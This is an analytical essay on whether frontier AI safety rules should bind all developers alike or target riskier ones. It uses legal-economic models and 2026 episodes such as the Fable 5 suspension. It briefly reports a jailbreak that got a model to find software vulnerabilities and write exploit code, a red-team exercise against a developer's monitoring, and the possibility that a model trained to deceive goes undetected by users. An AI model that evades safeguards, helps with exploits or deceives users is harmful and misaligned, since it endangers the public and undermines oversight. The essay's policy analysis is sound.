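# Uniform or Targeted AI Safety Rules When Regulators Cannot Tell Careful Developers from Risky Ones

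## Why a regulator may have to treat unlike developers alike

Governments that regulate the safety of advanced AI write most of their requirements for a class of companies, such as every company that trains models above a certain size. Only some of these companies would test their models, guard them against theft and hold back a dangerous release if no law required it, and a regulator often cannot tell which ones. Whether it makes sense to impose the same requirement on all of them when only some pose the danger is an old question in the theory of regulation.

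Suppose ten companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Eight are careful and two are careless. The regulator knows the proportion but not which two are careless. It could require all ten to let an outside body test each new model before release, but this would burden the eight careful companies while doing little for their safety. It could require nothing and leave the careless two alone. Or it could pick two companies at random to test, but it would miss both careless ones in 28 of the 45 possible pairs, about 62% of the time.

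The requirement on all ten is a uniform rule, also called a blanket rule, which binds every developer in a class equally, however safe each one is. A targeted rule binds only the developers the regulator judges riskier, or binds them more strictly. A developer is careful if its conduct would keep risk acceptably low without the rule, and risky otherwise. Because these definitions depend on conduct rather than motives, a well-meaning company that cannot secure its own servers counts as risky.

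In legal theory, a rule is over-inclusive if it binds people who do not pose the danger it is meant to prevent, and under-inclusive if it misses people who do. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a minimum driving age of sixteen as both. The law is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive, but age is an imperfect guide to responsibility, so it bars a responsible fifteen-year-old and allows a reckless adult. His other example is a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule, which excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear.

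Someone allowed to consider the purpose of the restaurant's no-dogs rule can let a guide dog in. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making, and contrasts it with rule-based decision-making, in which the rule counts as a reason even where it gives the wrong result. An official would have to recognise the careful developers among the ten before making exceptions for them, and they are harder to recognise than a guide dog.

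Exceptions and targeted rules therefore introduce a different kind of mistake. A false positive is a careful developer that the regulator wrongly classes as risky, and a false negative is a risky developer that it wrongly classes as careful. A uniform rule produces neither, because nobody sorts the developers within the class, but it is over-inclusive, which happens eight times in the example. A targeted rule is only as good as the sorting. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, points out that if officials assign cases to legal categories largely at random, the effect is much the same as if the law had never drawn the distinction. A developer that expects strict treatment to be assigned at random has no reason to become safer to avoid it.

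### Binding, strictness and inspection

People who argue about uniform and targeted rules often treat three choices as one: whom a rule binds, how much it requires of each party, and whom the regulator inspects. Traffic law makes these choices separately. Speed limits bind every driver, a lorry may have a lower limit than a car, and the police choose where to check speeds. Similarly, a legislature could bind all ten developers, require more of the largest, and send inspectors first to whichever had the most accidents last year. This last step is targeted enforcement, which means inspecting or sanctioning suspected offenders first, under a rule that may itself be uniform. Evidence that inspectors can find the worst offenders therefore does not by itself show that a legislature could have exempted everyone else.

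Lawmakers usually decide which companies a rule covers by setting a threshold for something measurable, such as revenue or training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model). Most frontier AI laws define a frontier developer by training compute. Such thresholds separate companies by size, not by how careful they are, so a rule can look targeted across the industry as a whole but uniform among the ten companies above the threshold.

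A law can also bind a developer that regulators don't know to question. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would require every covered developer to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that officials would first have to know whom to ask, and a company that uses its model only in-house gives no outward sign of having one.

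How strict to be is the choice for which economists have worked out the effect of ignorance most exactly. In the model that Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, sets out, each party spends an amount x on care. Care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care for a party is the x that minimises

x + p(x)h,

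the cost of care plus the expected harm, and it rises with h. Each party knows its own h. The regulator knows only how h varies across the parties, so it has to set one standard s for all of them, and the best it can do is to minimise

s + p(s)E(h),

where E(h) is the average harm. The best uniform standard is therefore the level of care that would suit a party of average dangerousness. Parties less dangerous than the average have to take more care than is worthwhile, and parties more dangerous than the average get away with too little.

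As an invented example, suppose the probability of an accident at care level x is p(x) = 1/(2 + x) for each of the ten developers. An accident does harm of 9 at each of the eight careful companies and 144 at each of the two careless ones, where poor containment lets it spread. The right levels of care are then 1 and 10. Average harm is 36, and the best single standard is 4. Under that standard, care and expected harm add up to 100 across the ten companies, which is 24 more than if the regulator could set each level separately. The standard requires four times the right level of care from the careful companies, which is the usual criticism of blanket rules, but it also requires only 40% of the right level from the careless ones.

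Shavell's parties differ in how much harm they would do, not in how willing they are to take care, so his model fits AI developers only roughly. It still shows that an alternative to uniform rules would need to use what each party alone knows. Legal liability for harm does this by letting each party decide how much care to take. But the parties take too little care under liability if the harm could exceed their assets or if victims might never sue. Shavell finds that liability and regulation together generally do better than either alone.

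A regulator may have to set uniform rules even when it can tell developers apart. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) study a regulator that must set the same capital requirement for banks whose compliance costs differ. They note that political and legal restrictions, or the cost of extra complexity, often prevent regulators from tailoring requirements to individual firms. A regulator that had identified the two careless developers might still lack the legal power to set stricter rules for them alone.

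### What regulators cannot see, and what developers do not know

The regulator in the example lacks one fact: which two developers are careless. Regulators of frontier AI lack several kinds of knowledge at once, and these gaps have different remedies.

A developer's character is its disposition to take care when care is expensive and nobody is watching. Officials get much of their information about developers from the developers themselves, and a careless developer has every reason to describe itself as careful. Kwon and Casper report that, as of January 2026, the laws of California and New York required large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The laws did not require the underlying evaluation data, and they gave officials no independent way to check the summaries, so a careless developer could submit much the same summary as a careful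 one.

There is still a case for self-reporting. Kaplow finds that it tends to be efficient where the people reporting can learn the facts much more cheaply than the government can, which surely describes AI developers. But he adds that the more finely the law distinguishes between cases, the more some people will gather information only to work out how best to report their conduct, not to improve it. A targeted rule that relied on self-reports would give developers a large financial incentive to do the same.

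An official might rightly believe that a company is generally careful and still not know what it did in a particular case. This problem is worst for models that a company uses internally, because the customers, researchers and journalists who report on released models do not see them. Internal models may also run with fewer safeguards. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research, and an internal system may have access to private code or the ability to launch training runs. Internal use can be extensive. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite a statement by Anthropic, a leading developer, that its Mythos model was "widely used internally" in the later stages of its development.

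A single inspection would not be enough to tell a careful developer from a risky one. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March the system may be substantially different, yet the developer may have had nothing to disclose, because no single change was large enough under its own criteria. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, keep inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

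Hidden conduct alone justifies inspections more than it justifies rules that bind every company. If officials could inspect any company cheaply and often, they could target requirements at those with bad practices. Hidden character is harder to address this way, because inspectors see how a company behaves under inspection and have to infer how it would behave otherwise.

Inspection cannot close the remaining gap in a regulator's knowledge, because the developer itself does not know how dangerous its next model will be. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. They therefore defined frontier models as those that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, since many of the precautions they proposed have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.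 They wrote that the models in use in 2023 did not appear to have such capabilities. In 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed a significant leap in the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model ahead of its release.

Developers can also be wrong about their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe a test in which David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had presumably not known about.

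In the case of the ten developers, each company could in principle have disclosed the relevant fact about itself. The problem is harder when a developer cannot tell whether its next model is dangerous, because then even an honest developer cannot reliably say whether it is one of the careful ones. Shavell extends his model to parties with incomplete knowledge, but he assumes that the regulator has the knowledge they lack. In the extension, harm has one component that only the party knows and another, common to all parties, that only the regulator knows, so the regulator can raise the standard when parties underestimate the danger. In frontier AI, probably neither side knows the common component. That is a reason to cover every developer whose next model could be dangerous, but not those whose models plainly could not be, and it leaves open how strict the requirement should be.

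### Fixing the content of the law before or after the fact

Lawmakers can also either specify what a requirement means before people act or leave an official or a court to decide afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) calls the first kind of requirement a "rule" and the second a "standard". A list of substances that nobody may release into the water supply is a rule, whereas a ban on releasing "hazardous substances" is a standard if courts decide later what is hazardous. The term "uniform rule" is broader and covers both kinds. For example, "Every developer must take reasonable care" is a uniform rule because it binds all ten companies alike, but Kaplow would call it a standard.

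Rules generally take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Kaplow separates these differences from how finely the law distinguishes between cases. A rule can be more detailed than a standard, though people often assume the opposite. A tax code, fixed in advance, is far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if a court asked it what somebody ought to pay. So a legislature could write a rule with different requirements for different developers, and an official could apply a standard to all of them in the same rough way.

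Rules and standards require different knowledge. To write a rule, lawmakers have to know in advance which precautions work. They do not need to know anything about a particular company's character, and an inspector only has to establish the facts the rule names, such as whether an outside body tested the model. A standard lets officials wait until the science is better, but somebody must then judge whether a developer took enough care with a particular model, which requires examining closely what the developer did.

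*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that frontier AI regulation start mostly with high-level principles, such as that systems should be safe and secure, and move towards specific rules over time. It assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but can still judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules for them. It also calls for regulators and third parties to oversee compliance closely. The recommendation seems to depend heavily on this oversight, because an official who cannot see a developer's internal conduct has little to go on except the developer's account of itself.

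A regulator that waits to set a precise rule can learn from how firms behave in the meantime, but that behaviour can also mislead it. In the model of Kotowski and colleagues, banks first act under a vague standard, and the regulator infers compliance costs from their behaviour before it settles the requirement. This inference is often useful when there are many small banks. But a single large bank can deliberately hold less capital than it should because it foresees that the regulator will not order an expensive correction later. Fixing the rule in advance prevents this. Ten frontier developers are probably more like the one large bank than the many small ones, so a regulator should be wary of inferring their costs or carefulness from what they do before the rule is settled.

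A regulator that cannot tell which two of ten developers are careless may have no better option than a rule for all ten. Whether it should adopt one depends first on whether a uniform rule would do more good on balance than the targeting a real regulator could manage. Even if it would, the rule may be unfair to the eight careful developers, who carry a burden because of what the other two might do. A further question is whether the eight are obliged to comply, even when they have good grounds to think they would be just as safe without the rule.

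## The case for binding every developer

The simplest argument for a uniform rule is that when nobody can tell which two of the ten developers are careless, only a rule for all ten is sure to reach both. A rule that bound five developers chosen at random would reach both 22% of the time, and one that bound nine would miss one of the two 20% of the time.

Anthropic faced a similar problem with its own customers in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its safeguards against misuse. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests for help with cyberattacks. Because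 classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless.

The suspension also shows where the argument falls short. If a regulator cannot tell dangerous people from harmless ones, any partial measure will miss some of the dangerous ones, but that alone does not justify a measure that covers everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company was recalling a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Very few of them could have been dangerous. Letting an outside body test each new model is far less burdensome, so the coverage argument is much stronger for testing than for bans.

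The argument also rests on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the regulator has no useful information about which companies are careful. If it were nearly certain that three of them were, binding those three would add almost nothing. The second is that the careless companies will change what they do. If the two careless companies file the paperwork and carry on as before, the rule burdens only the eight that take it seriously.

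### Care as a handicap in a race

A uniform rule may also protect careful developers from pressure to become careless. Testing and securing a model takes time and money, so a company that does both can fall behind rivals that don't. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model this as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a randomly drawn capability c and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing.

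Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice whenever

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e,

so the leader cannot go above Δ/e without inviting the runner-up to overtake it. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader takes a fifth of the possible precautions and accepts an 80% chance of disaster, although with no rival it would take every precaution. More teams tend to mean a smaller gap at the front, and therefore a less safe winner. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. That is a reason for caution about safety rules that make companies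 reveal how capable their next model is.

If a rule holds both teams to s = 1, both scores fall by the same amount, so the more capable team still wins, and it wins safely. If the rule bound only the leader, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.8. In this model, the careful team needs its rival to be under the same rule even if the regulator knows which team is which. The race argument, unlike the coverage argument, therefore doesn't depend on the regulator's ignorance.

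Anthropic's policy now resembles the leader's position in the model, because the company's willingness to pause development depends on something very like Δ. It had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, accuses all three leading developers of retreating from or working around their own safety commitments over the past two years.

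Later in 2026, leading developers asked for restraint that would apply to their competitors too. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. He feared that a group of AI agents could take control of the whole internet within six to twelve months, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation a few days earlier, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety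 rules* (2026). President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down as "negative forces".

The steps Anthropic offered to take alone and those it wanted others to join fit the race argument fairly well. Hosting an evaluator barely slows a company relative to its rivals, so it can do that alone, but slowing down would leave it far behind unless they slowed down too.

But national rules don't bind every rival. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) notes that American labs also compete with increasingly capable Chinese open-source models. In the race model, if a law holds American companies to safety level s, a foreign rival that takes no precautions can win whenever it is less than s behind the leader. A rule for every American developer would therefore relieve the pressure between American companies but might increase the pressure from abroad. How serious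 this is depends on how far behind the foreign rivals are and how much a precaution slows a company down. A pause slows it by definition, but outside testing that runs alongside other work may hardly slow it.

The argument is also convenient for the companies that make it, because any developer can claim that it would be careful if its rivals had to be. A regulator can reasonably accept that competition erodes care without accepting a particular company's account of what it would do if its rivals were bound too. Whether a careful developer should hold back even when its rivals do not is a separate moral question.

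### Why companies hide less and lobby less

Uniform rules may also give companies less reason to hide how cheaply they can comply. A regulator that sets requirements company by company will be tempted to demand more from companies with low compliance costs. Those companies then have a reason to conceal their costs, even if that means using a worse method. Economists call this a ratchet problem, because good performance this year raises next year's target. *The Strategic Benefits of Uniform Environmental Standards* (Heyes and Simons, 2010) argues that requiring uniformity partly solves it.

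Suppose one of the ten developers finds a way to monitor its internal models that would save it $3 million this year. If it adopts the method, the regulator will learn that it can comply cheaply and will tighten that developer's requirements, costing it $5 million next year. The developer is better off keeping the expensive method and saying nothing. Now suppose the regulator must set one standard for all ten developers, based on their average cost. The average falls by only a tenth of the drop in the developer's own cost, so the tighter standard costs the developer about $0.5 million. It therefore adopts the method, the regulator learns that cheaper monitoring is possible, and the standard rises slightly for everyone.

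The regulator in this example has made no promise about future standards, and Heyes and Simons do not assume it can make one. Uniformity works because the regulator must require the same of every firm, so each firm's treatment depends on the industry average. The protection weakens as the number of firms falls. With four developers instead of ten, one company's discovery would cost it $1.25 million, and with one developer there would be no protection.

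In an industry with few firms, a company might even want to show the regulator what is possible. Puller models firms that innovate to bring stricter regulation on the whole industry and raise their rivals' costs. This incentive can offset some of the harm from hiding. It is also a reason to look closely when a developer that already takes expensive precautions asks the government to require them of everybody.

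The main limitation is that an AI regulator wants to know more than compliance costs. Under a uniform standard, a developer may reveal that it has found a cheap safeguard, but one that has broken the standard still faces its own penalty and has as much reason as before to keep quiet. Heyes and Simons describe only a partial remedy, and they find some settings where uniformity is undesirable.

Uniform rules also affect lobbying, for a similar reason. *Lobbying and uniform disclosure regulation* (Friedman and Heinle, 2016) models a regulator that tries to stop the insiders of two firms from diverting money to themselves. An insider who succeeds gains D, which differs between the firms. The regulator chooses a strictness for each firm, defined as the probability that it prevents the diversion, but each insider can first lobby for weaker rules. Lobbying effort B makes strict rules harder for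 the regulator to impose and costs the insider cB²/2, so a higher c makes lobbying more expensive.

If the regulator can treat the firms separately, one more unit of lobbying lowers the strictness a firm faces by one unit, and the insider lobbies up to

B = D/c.

If the regulator must treat them alike, it responds only to average lobbying. The same unit of effort lowers the strictness by half a unit, and the other firm enjoys the benefit without paying for it. Each insider now lobbies only up to

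B = D/(2c),

half as much as before. By the same reasoning, each of ten firms under a single rule would lobby a tenth as much as it would for a rule of its own.

Less lobbying means stricter rules on average, but the worse firm may still divert more. The table below applies the model to invented numbers. The diversion is worth 0.4 to the insider at the better firm and 1.2 to the insider at the worse one, and every dollar diverted destroys another dollar of value.

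| Cost of lobbying | Type of rule | Strictness for the better firm | Strictness for the worse firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (c = 1.25) | Separate | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Low (c = 1.25) | Uniform | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| High (c = 4) | Separate | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| High (c = 4) | Uniform | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When lobbying is cheap, the insiders at both firms talk the regulator out of most of its rules, and uniformity doubles the strictness even for the worse firm. When lobbying is expensive, the regulator was already dealing well with the worse firm, and uniformity drags its strictness down towards the average. Friedman and Heinle calculate that a legislature should insist on complete uniformity when

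q²(2cλ − 1) ≤ 1,

where q measures how much the firms differ and λ is the value destroyed per dollar diverted. In the example q is 0.5 and λ is 1, so complete uniformity is best as long as c is no higher than 2.5. Above that, the legislature should let the regulator distinguish between the firms to some degree. The case for a single rule is therefore strongest where companies are alike and officials are easy to influence.

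The second condition may well hold in Washington. Reuters describes Congress as heavily lobbied by large technology companies, and Congress has yet to pass a federal AI law. But the model leaves out much of how companies lobby. Friedman and Heinle assume that firms cannot form lobbying groups, but a handful of AI developers could easily share the cost of a campaign for a weak common rule, which would remove the free-rider problem. They also assume that no one can lobby to change the commitment to uniformity, but companies can lobby over which developers the uniform rule covers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, proposes rules only for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. According to ARI, each of the three leading developers has published its own blueprint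 for federal legislation, so the temptation to leave the work to others has evidently not stopped them.

### The power to single out a company

Requirements for particular companies also give officials a power they can abuse or use erratically. The main recent example is the order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed a public break between Anthropic and the Trump administration. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

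On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. According to the law firm summary Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), the order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models.

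A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to a few trusted partners. It released Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. On the evening of June 12 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could access either model. The department threatened criminal and civil penalties, and within hours both models were offline worldwide.

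The government cited national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, defended the order. In his account, summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable, and officials resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers those controls, told a House committee in July that the decision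 rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. When it repeated the exercise, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including competitors' models, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless requests more often.

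The government then lifted the restrictions in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of June 26 that allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and that Lutnick said his officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. Anthropic restored access on July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

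In the meantime, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government approved. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed, and it sent the government the names of customers and received feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, partly because it keeps the best tools from users. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre evaluated the model while OpenAI's engineers answered questions in Washington. It also notes that a government-curated list of users went beyond the voluntary review in Trump's order.

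Critics saw this as a licensing system that no legislature had created. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" (quoted in Roytburg and Nolan). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, complained that it had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that the government had imposed the preclearance that the June 2 order disclaimed, and had done so selectively, on a company it disliked. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (quoted in CyberScoop).

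Whether officials were punishing Anthropic is hard to establish. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein wrote three days after it that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But the complaint about Fable 5 came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and within two weeks OpenAI faced restrictions as well. Still, for similar capabilities, Anthropic received a binding order with criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo and three other House members asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. Without published criteria, companies cannot tell whether officials are treating them fairly or punishing them.

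A uniform rule restrains officials because it is much harder to be severe with every developer than with one. Anthropic claimed that recalling every model with a weakness like Fable 5's would essentially halt new releases across the industry. If that is even roughly right, an official who had to apply the same standard to OpenAI and Google would have faced opposition from all three companies and their customers, even if each had some reason to leave the lobbying to the others. The official would then have had to decide whether the weakness justified so much disruption.

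The government's defenders can reply that general rules take too long to write. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when Lutnick acted, and Kessler said that such letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as an export licence. He also told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. If a model gave a foreign military a working cyberweapon, few people would want officials to wait for a rule that covered everyone.

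A deeper difficulty is that any enforceable rule needs someone to decide when a particular company has broken it. After the episode, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Yet its proposal would let the government block individual models, and Amodei had argued for such a power, with protection against political favouritism, days before the letter arrived. According to Reuters, Anthropic's draft bill would require a federal judge to order any suspension. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Those safeguards address most of what went wrong in June, and they would work for a targeted rule as well as a uniform one. A rule that bound only some developers, by published criteria and with a right of appeal, might be harder to abuse than one that bound all developers but let officials enforce it against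 whomever they liked.

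## The case for aiming rules at the riskier developers

People who favour targeted rules mostly accept that officials cannot directly check how careful a developer is. They argue that rules should fall on those who create the danger, and that regulators can still look for visible signs of it. The signs they usually propose are how people use a company's models, how much computing went into training them, the company's size, and whether its systems have already caused incidents.

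Many legislators support the principle. Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman, said of a federal bill he co-sponsors that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The California Legislature said in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, that it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

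Targeting also lets regulators concentrate their limited staff on the riskier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that even a government with unlimited money would be short of officials with the time and technical competence to oversee frontier AI. Suppose an agency employs thirty people who can evaluate a model. If the law covers ten developers, each can have three evaluators. If it covers three hundred, each evaluator has ten developers, and the dangerous ones get no more attention than the rest. The coverage argument for uniform rules doesn't account for this loss of scrutiny as more developers are covered.

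An imperfect sign of danger can also be useful. If a visible feature narrowed the search to four of the ten developers, including both careless ones, a rule for those four would cover everyone it needed to and spare six careful companies. The case for targeting therefore depends heavily on how good the available signs are.

### The SB 1047 veto and regulation by use

The best-known dispute over these signs concerned SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, after an amendment, at least $100 million worth of computing. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", which meant certain outcomes causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and to write plans for preventing them. The state's attorney general could have sued if a developer's failure to comply caused such a harm.

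Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered models based on their cost and size instead of their actual risks. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one or more so, and that a law covering only large models could give the public a false sense of security. The bill would also have applied stringent standards to the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system operated in a high-risk environment, took part in critical decisions or used sensitive data. In Schauer's terms, Newsom thought the bill both under-inclusive and over-inclusive. He still agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

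Some observers doubted that these were Newsom's real reasons. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk had cautiously supported it. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, noted the heavy lobbying and did not believe that Newsom thought the bill too narrow. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and depends no more than SB 1047 did on how people use a model. But SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of care. Newsom therefore probably objected more to SB 1047's strictness than to its criteria for which developers to cover.

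His argument still deserves an answer on its merits, because for some kinds of AI, how a system is used is a good indicator of how dangerous it is. If a bank uses a narrow system to decide on loans, the possible harms are fairly predictable, and the bank is well placed to check for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that impact assessments could be reasonable in such cases.

Targeting rules by use works much less well for frontier models. All ten developers sell general-purpose systems that customers use for tasks as different as medical letters and holiday plans, so use hardly distinguishes one developer from another. Users cannot do much about the most worrying faults either. If training has made a model tend to deceive people, its users generally cannot detect this and may be the ones deceived. A rule that applies when a customer uses a model also comes too late to prevent dangers that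 arise inside the company during training.

Regulation by use can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect access to jobs, banking, healthcare and other services, and its definition of a "decision" included small steps towards the final one. An employer that posted a job advertisement on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the post. Such a bill targets dangerous uses, but most of the people it binds have nothing to do with frontier risks.

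### Training compute

Rules based on compute can apply earlier than rules based on use, because a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before the model exists. A legal duty can therefore begin before anyone knows what the model can do. SB 53, for example, covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model.

Compute is a rough measure of danger, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no machine learning research shows that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. SB 1047's supporters mostly presented the figure as a proxy that would cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time, but they object that this one is getting worse.

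Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in late 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the model reason at length before answering, whereas many people had expected the company's next major model to be much larger than GPT-4. o1 did far better than other models at mathematics and programming, and its results improved when it was given more computing power to reason with after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, but it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, so a regulator who looked only at training compute would have seen nothing unusual about it.

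Deciding which computing counts is also hard. If a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on initial training, 0.15 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning and 0.1 × 10²⁶ on generating artificial training data, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. Leaving out the artificial data lowers it to 0.95 × 10²⁶, just under the threshold. SB 53 settles part of this by counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but its definition does not mention the computing used to produce training data. Two states could answer such questions differently, so the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not in the other.

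An alternative is to regulate models that have dangerous capabilities, regardless of what it took to train them. This is much closer to what the regulator cares about. But finding out what a model can do often requires testing it, and the developer usually does the testing. If a dangerous result triggers regulation, a company can stay unregulated by not testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful while the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. They would be cautious even about a rule that applied only when a model clearly showed highly dangerous capabilities.

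### The size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should cover large AI companies instead of particular models or uses, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one.

Some proponents of targeted rules compare AI companies with banks. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, which makes sense because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank behind it fails, which is why much financial regulation applies to the institution. An AI system is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on whether the company keeps monitoring it, fixes new jailbreaks and protects it from tampering.

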